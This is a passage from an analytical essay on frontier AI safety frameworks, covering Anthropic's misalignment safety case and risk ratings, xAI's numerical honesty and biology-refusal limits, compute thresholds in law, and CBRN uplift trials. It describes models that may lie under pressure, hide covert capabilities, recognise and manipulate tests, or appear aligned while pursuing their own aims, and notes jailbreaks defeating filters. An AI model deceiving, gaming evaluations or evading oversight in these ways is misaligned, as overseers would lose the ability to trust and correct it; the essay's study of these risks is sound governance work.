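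Clymer and his co-authors did not think safety cases could replace thresholds. They recommended that regulators set a limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome, and that reviewers consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's case for it. This answers Leveson's objection in principle, but it requires a second group of people who know the model nearly as well as its developers do, and few such people work outside the companies.

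### Google DeepMind's release rule

Google DeepMind makes some of its release decisions by reviewing safety cases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists critical capability levels, the company's version of capability thresholds. Under the September 2025 edition, when a model reaches a level concerned with misuse, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case arguing that they make the risk of severe harm acceptably low. It makes the model generally available only after one of its governance bodies has found the case adequate. The same edition also extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

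The rule clearly requires the argument and the review to come before the release, but it is much less clear about what the argument has to establish. DeepMind does not say what level of risk is "acceptable", and the body that judges the case is part of the company that wants to release the model.

Other developers have left the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that does not state its risk tolerance still implies one through the safeguards it considers sufficient, but outsiders cannot easily challenge that tolerance or notice when it loosens.

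DeepMind could fairly reply that any figure it gave would be spurious, because estimates of AI risk vary so widely. But a measurable condition doesn't have to be a probability. A company could promise, for instance, not to release a model if a team of outside experts got past its safeguards within a stated number of hours. The condition would be crude and the number of hours a guess, but a reader could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

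### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was closer to a fixed rule. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of protections the company had to have in place. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has since moved in two stages towards arguments.

In the first stage, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It explained that tests written in advance could miss new risks, or could be triggered well before a model was dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it had become impractical for the board to approve them beforehand.

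The second stage concerned the safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, still uses the safety levels to describe current protections but no longer uses them to set requirements for future models, because Anthropic found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". The company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which measures will then make it safe.

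So for each threshold, the policy says that a developer should make "a strong argument" that a particular kind of harm will not happen. One threshold concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, including models used inside AI companies. The developer should argue that these systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. While the danger is only plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the models are unable to do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer needs more evidence about the models' behaviour and the restrictions on them.

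This is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for misalignment but does not guarantee that it will, because future models may be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

This flexibility is reasonable when a developer does not know what its next model will be able to do, but the hard part becomes setting the standard of evidence rather than the level. The policy does not define "strong", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally through regulation and until then through auditors or standards bodies.

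For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must see the internal criticism of the assessment before deciding, and they then share their decision with the board. Full outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also ask for a review at any time.

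Some of the policy's other provisions would have helped with the Nimrod. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It must give the complete report to at least 200 employees, which would make it hard to hide a large number of unresolved hazards from colleagues. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but independence would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure, which Haddon-Cave described as not reading the reports.

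### A worked example: the argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more than 60 pages long, making it one of the longest safety arguments that any AI developer has made public. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a second system called Model 2. Anthropic had not released Model 2, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* offers several possible reasons why Model 2 was not released, including that it was too dangerous.

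Six of the argument's eight top-level claims deal with particular kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a model's behaviour in nearly all situations and "context-dependent" if it appears only in certain ones.

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the danger | Claim about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |
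| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Deliberately engineered by somebody | Risk is low (Claim 8) | No separate top-level claim |

The other two claims support the whole argument. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without people noticing. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. In the terms used by Clymer and his co-authors, Claim 1 is mostly an argument from inability, Claim 3 from trustworthiness, and Claims 5 and 6 from control.

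This layout lets a critic identify exactly where the argument is weak. Claim 3, for example, rests on four supporting claims. Anthropic judges hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current models. Two arguments about training support a judgment of "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines these into "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the four arguments are largely independent, because each then reduces the doubt left by the others. If one mistake could undermine several of them, the combined argument is little stronger than the strongest argument alone.

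The same issue affects the argument as a whole, and some invented figures show how much it can matter. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The chance of both is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is wrong, and that in this case the first figure rises to 20% and the second to 80%. The overall chance becomes

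0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, nine times the original estimate. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that one claim is mistaken. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also includes the possibilities that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

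Publishing such a list is a clear improvement on the Nimrod case, in which the customer signed off without understanding how much was unresolved. Anthropic's argument also faintly resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". In the February *Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in the corresponding section was headed "Prior expectations" and began with experience of earlier models. By August, that experience was only one of four supports for Claim 3. The change is sensible, because a good record with weaker models may be poor evidence about a stronger one.

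### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of this risk has risen in small steps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company wrote as practice for later obligations, rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had promised such reports for its later models to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" judgements about whether each model had crossed a threshold.

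For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted to errors that reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable systems, and said that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August 2026 Anthropic raised the rating to "low", although it thought the evidence might still have supported "very low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated two of the report's four threats worse than before, neither of them above "low".

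The direction of these changes is informative, and Anthropic deserves credit for raising a rating when it could have defended the old one. The size of the change is much harder to interpret because, without a figure or definition for each rating, "low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times. The policy also does not name a rating at which work must stop. Instead, the company has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, so a reader who knows the rating still cannot predict the decision.

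### METR's review

METR published its review of the misalignment section in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises it as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. A reviewer can consistently hold both views, because they may have other grounds for believing the conclusion. But this is awkward for a policy that asks for a strong argument, because if reviewers accept the conclusion more readily than the reasoning, the written case contributes less to their confidence than it appears to.

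Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the company's checks. Still, reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning more easily than facts the developer left out. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data.

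Better access may not be enough either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing safety cases is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, which makes them easier to criticise, but they are not standardised, and it is hard to say what observation would refute "somewhat likely". Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may have learned only to do that. An inspector who doubted the Nimrod's safety case could have opened the aircraft and looked at the duct, but METR's reviewers had no comparable way to check a model's aims.

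## Numerical criteria for AI: xAI's release tests, Anthropic's first policy and compute limits in law

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has followed a rule that uses words such as "low" or "strong". A few AI rules use numbers instead. xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted numerical limits on two tests as its criteria for releasing a model. Anthropic's first policy specified how often the company would test its models and how much safety margin it would keep. Legislators use the amount of computing that goes into a model to decide which developers their laws apply to.

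### xAI's two limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, set two criteria for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on a test called MASK.

xAI developed the biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It wanted its models to withhold detailed help with particular steps towards a weapon, such as acquiring a listed pathogen or getting around export controls. Filters check conversations for these topics and return a brief refusal.

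MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. For each of its 1,000 questions, testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact neutrally and compare the answers. A reader's comment on the AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives an example. The model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist and no to the neutral question, it has lied.

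### How the limits relate to harm

xAI was most concerned about events that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It did not explain how either limit would keep such events rare, and the same score can be consistent with very different risks.

Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted questions, and each rewording gives the user an independent 4% chance of an answer. A user who tries 20 wordings of one question has a 56% chance of getting an answer. But if an attacker needs answers to five questions and can ask each only once, the chance of getting all five is about one in 10 million. The limit also does not specify whether the questions include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The AI Lab Watch post points out that a user who finds one jailbreak that always works can use it every time, whatever the model's average answer rate.

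That omission could change whether a model passes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when testers added text meant to trick it. The model may refuse some of the questions that get past the filter, but it would have to refuse more than three-quarters of them to meet the limit under attack.

The limit also doesn't account for the harm of refusing too much, since a model that refused every biology question would pass. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, has since said that refusing routine biological work is as serious a risk as aiding misuse.

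The MASK limit is harder to defend because evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can improve its score without becoming more honest. According to the AI Lab Watch post, Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%. If it had evaded another 14% of the questions instead of lying, it would have passed with a score of 49% while still answering only 14% honestly.

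The post's main objection is that MASK tests whether a model lies when its instructions push it to. People concerned about losing control of AI worry more about a model that pursues its own aims while behaving well enough to be trusted, and such a model could get a perfect score. xAI's view that deception makes loss of control more likely is plausible, because people will struggle to supervise a model that lies readily. That justifies measuring honesty, but it doesn't justify accepting lies on up to half the questions.

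Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, graded twelve companies' frameworks as a whole in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a company could in principle earn credit for a precise number that has little to do with the danger.

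### What happened when models took the tests

xAI broke the MASK limit within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model built for programming. xAI wrote that this did not "pose serious concerns", because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for programming models, and xAI acknowledged in the same document that people could use this one for general chat. The framework did allow for the possibility that a release's benefits might outweigh a bad benchmark result, but xAI did not invoke that clause.

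| Model | Date of results | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
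| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |

Grok 4 Fast passed or failed depending on whether it reasoned before answering. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful cut its dishonesty rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. xAI deployed the model without those sentences and recommended that customers who cared about truthfulness add them.

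Grok 4.1 scored 49% with reasoning. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, that score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be above 50%. xAI had not specified how sure it needed to be that the true rate was below 50%.

### How the numbers disappeared

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the first framework in December, kept both limits. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June 2026, has neither. xAI now reviews risk tiers, to which the document attaches no numbers, adds safety margins and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

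SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reported that the new model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the framework's "safety thresholds". The June framework gives no threshold that a reader could compare with the scores.

SpaceXAI had also changed how it graded MASK. The new version does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and it gives dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6. The change is reasonable, since a model told to act as a zoo's marketing assistant may not be trying to deceive anyone. But nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the fall from 27% came from more lenient grading rather than more honest models.

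### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A school whose funding depends on exam results may teach pupils to pass exams without teaching them much else. Exam results were informative before only because schools had less reason to aim at them.

The AI Lab Watch post applies this to MASK, arguing that the more a developer optimises for a low dishonesty rate, the less informative the rate becomes. A developer can lower it by making the model more honest, but also by making it more evasive or adding an instruction that happens to work on this test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model's better score might come from improved instruction-following. That could be a real gain, but a model that is honest because it follows instructions well may also follow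 an instruction to lie. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Keeping a test's questions secret and replacing them often makes the test harder to optimise for, but also makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce or compare over time. An independent tester could hold the questions, but outsiders would then have to trust the tester instead of the developer.

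### Anthropic's first year

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, also contained precise requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the end of the three-month interval.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy listed for testing autonomy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to change the policy first.
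- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the first two, because staff used the extra three days to improve the tests, and Anthropic believed the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

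The missing buffer was a more serious problem. Anthropic had wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still so far from a dangerous ability that one trained with six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would be unlikely to have it. This requires forecasting what the larger model could do, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident forecasts. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it thought was safe while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but it said it might later need quantitative predictions.

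The deadline was therefore the easiest requirement to check but the least important for safety. The buffer mattered much more, and nobody knew how to measure it. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. The flexibility made sense for the deadline but didn't help anyone measure how far a model was from danger.

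### Elicitation and weak tests

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The techniques missing from some of Anthropic's tests included chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers count only the best.

These choices can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of completing each task on any attempt. It will score about 20% with one attempt per task and about 89% with ten independent attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if a real attacker could make ten attempts and recognise a success, but not if a failed attempt would end the attack.

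A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Testers can reduce this doubt by giving the model search tools, removing safeguards that would make it refuse, and spending more time on prompts, but they can't prove that nobody will find a better method later. A high score is easier to interpret in this respect, because it shows that at least one method works.

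Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. Two of xAI's 2025 model cards reported that models answered 0% of the harmful requests in its standard refusal test. xAI then discovered that an error had limited earlier tests to the English prompts, so the 0% results did not cover the other five languages in the test. When xAI ran all six languages on Grok 4.1, the model answered 5% to 7% of the requests, though some of the increase may be due to the change of model.

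### Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by choosing a quantity that doesn't depend on testing the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

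That would put it just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted the same figure.

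A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the estimate does not depend on elicitation. Compute is also a fair guide to ability among models trained in similar ways at about the same time. The link weakens as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations a little over two years later.

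Developers can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's written reasoning. xAI has described this as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing, and says it protects its own models from being copied this way. A fixed compute threshold will therefore tend to miss a growing number of capable models. The EU's law allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk.

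### Four laws that count developers but not risk

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show they comply with the AI Act. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Rules | Whom they cover | Position in December 2026 |
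|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, unless exempted, and of other models the Commission designates | Duties in force since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
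| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Registration open, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These rules are much less precise about how much risk a developer may take. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition quantifies the harm's severity but not its likelihood. Each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. Developers that follow the EU's Code define risk tiers and explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. xAI's June 2026 framework uses the Code's terms throughout but contains no numerical limit.

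Legislators have a reason for leaving this to developers. Ziosi and colleagues note that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus on managing its risks, and a number written into law is slow to correct. But leaving it to developers can discourage them from making precise commitments. SaferAI's researchers report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to prove a violation when a company has promised a dishonesty rate below 50% than when it has promised to use its judgement. xAI removed its limits six months after SB 53 took effect, but its new framework does not explain why, and the timing alone is poor evidence that the threat of a fine was the reason.

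### The case for crude numbers

The AI Lab Watch post called xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" but could still use them to hold the company to account. Anyone could compare the framework with the Grok Code Fast 1 results and see that xAI had broken its own rule, although the company had not directly acknowledged doing so.

This works only if the company publishes the result as well as the limit. According to the same post, xAI had not disclosed whether it met its limit on restricted questions. In April 2026, while that limit was still in its framework, xAI reported only that its filter blocked "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge.

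Numbers this crude are also better suited to deciding which models need close examination than to deciding which are safe. A compute threshold that wrongly includes a harmless model causes the developer some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but people may die if a release test wrongly passes a dangerous one.

A release test can still set a minimum standard. A model that readily answers restricted questions in a simple test is not ready for release, whatever its other merits. Developers should have to provide further evidence before releasing a model that refuses all the questions, because it may still be dangerous.

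## Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons

The threshold that first led Anthropic to tighten a model's safeguards was whether the model could help people without specialist training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. This threshold has no numerical cutoff, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. Anthropic also added a second threshold for novel weapons and later rewrote that one.

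### What the words leave open

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, called the threshold CBRN-3. A model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

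"Significantly help" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase in the chance of success. Raising a novice's chance from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies it by ten but adds very little risk. Karnofsky's version of this threshold, by contrast, specified a chance of success, a budget and a period of months.

"Basic technical backgrounds" covers both a computer scientist who has never worked in a laboratory and a biology graduate who has spent three years in one. An appendix narrowed the phrase to groups with funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start, but didn't specify the amount of funding or the size of the group.

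The appendix also differed on which stages a model had to help with. The main text required a model to help people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while the appendix required only help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that was useful for only one of these stages could cross the threshold in the appendix but not the one in the main text.

Testers were supposed to compare people using the model with people using the online resources of 2023, a fixed baseline, though Anthropic acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The test for safeguards was whether attackers could get information that greatly increased their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools", a baseline that changes because those tools improve every year.

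Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the threshold to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Version 2.2 had no such qualification, so a weapon that could kill a few dozen people might have counted. Version 3.4 uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and declines to adopt the figures in laws such as California's. Readers therefore have to guess how large an attack must be, and whether "serious potential" describes the weapon's power or the likelihood that it would work.

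Anthropic knew the public wording was incomplete. A footnote in version 2.2 says the company was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and kept a confidential list of the abilities that would concern it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed list could guide an attacker, but outsiders therefore can't check whether a model has reached the threshold that its staff apply.

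### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

On 22 May 2025, eight days after the policy took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it had not determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

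Part of the evidence was a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points.

The ratio between the two scores is about 2.5. Anthropic had tentatively estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 would add significant risk. The result was just within the acceptable range. But if both averages were off by their full margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's figures.

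The ratio of scores also doesn't measure how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack. If an attack fails whenever one step is wrong, a plan that is 63% right may be no more useful than one that is 25% right. But a model that supplies the one step a group could not work out for itself might raise the group's chances far more than 2.5 times. The trial showed that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it did not measure how many more of them could have carried one out.

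Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution because its rule required evidence of safety and its evidence was inconclusive. It could still sell Opus 4, and it later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. The rule would have been much harder to follow if it had required the company to withhold the model when in doubt.

Anthropic had also just made the safeguard requirements slightly easier to meet. Version 2.2 removed a requirement to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting unfiltered answers, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it,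 so people may suspect that the deadline influenced the reasoning.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model with "High" biological capability, meaning one that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the new system could do this, but as a precaution it treated the system as having High capability.

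The two companies had written their rules separately and tested different systems, so the difficulty was not unique to Anthropic's wording. Both applied the safeguards without having to claim that their model was dangerous. That made the decision easier, but it left the public with little idea of what evidence would have convinced either company that its model had crossed the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

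In early 2026 Anthropic was still in the same position, which it called the "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that it was high either.

A quick test loses its value when harmless models start to pass it too. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model could give dangerous help, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

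| How often harmless models pass | Chance the model is dangerous if it passes | Chance the model is dangerous if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 46% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 32% | 4% |

Either result is informative when only 10% of harmless models pass. If 90% pass, a fail is still reassuring but rare, and a pass raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 30% to 32%. The test is the same, but models have learned enough textbook biology to pass it whether or not they could guide somebody through the practical work.

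Harder questions have the same weakness if they still measure knowledge. People who attempt laboratory work also need manual skill, patience and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. A written test measures how much a model knows about these things rather than how much it helps people with them.

The ambiguity also undermined one purpose of Anthropic's thresholds. The company had hoped that evidence that a model had reached one would persuade governments and other developers to act as well, but it concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for this. A company can add filters to its own product because it is unsure, but it will struggle to convince a rival or a legislature to accept burdens for the same reason.

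### A laboratory trial and its limits

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it called "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions. The trial was most likely the one published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Between June and August 2025, its researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with AI models. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

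Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is much better evidence than a quiz because it had a control group and measured hands-on ability. It counts against the claim that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers. Mowshowitz, discussing a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42, was not much worried by a figure of that size. He was more concerned about a tenfold acceleration, or about people doing things they previously could not do at all.

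But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome, because so few people in either group succeeded. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as they did here, a trial of this size has less than a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. To have an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. Even a trial that large would measure only the average effect. A real attacker might be unusually able or persistent, and the trial was not designed to measure how much AI helps the best one in a thousand people.

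The trial's models were also old by the time its results appeared. It ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Researchers need months to recruit people, supervise the work and analyse the results, and they can't usefully switch to a newer model halfway through. Anthropic gave this delay as a main reason its evidence remained ambiguous.

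Because of the delay, a study can establish that a threshold has been crossed but can rarely show that the newest model is still below it. If novices had done far better with a model from mid-2025, Anthropic could have assumed that its later models were at least as helpful. The novices did not do far better, so the trial shows little about a stronger model released since.

Developers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready for each new model, though a trial would still take weeks. They could also set an earlier warning level, much like Karnofsky's buffer. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that companies are biased towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold because measurement is difficult, and that intermediate levels would push them towards caution.

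### The separate threshold for novel weapons

A model might also help experts design something worse than any existing weapon. Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025, and by early 2026 it had become a threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.3 of the policy, in force from 26 May 2026, reworded the threshold, and version 3.4 kept the new wording.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Early 2026 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
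|---|---|---|---|
| Help required | "Substantially uplift" development | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who receives it | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Harm | Not stated | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

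The early 2026 wording comes from two secondary accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the help required, and hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* records the level of harm. Under the current wording, a team using the model must be able to complete the whole process, from design to deployment, that would require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the AI models of 2023 were available.

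Mowshowitz thinks substitution for specialists is a reasonable main scenario but worries about treating it as the only one. Without replacing anyone, a model could make a team's specialists five times faster or solve the one problem on which they were stuck. Either might make an attack much more likely.

The wording mattered within three months. According to The Next Web, the August 2026 *Risk Report* found that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. A model that may provide "significant uplift" would be hard to place clearly below the old threshold of "significantly help". Anthropic might still have concluded that its models fell short of the old threshold, which required a far worse catastrophe, but it would have had to justify that conclusion.

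Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". This explanation has some merit. "Functionally substitute" gives testers a more definite comparison than "significantly help", because they can check whether the model does what a particular kind of specialist does. The new wording also lowers the level of harm, which makes the threshold stricter in that respect. Still, a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should publish its assessment under both wordings, so that readers can see whether the change affected the result.

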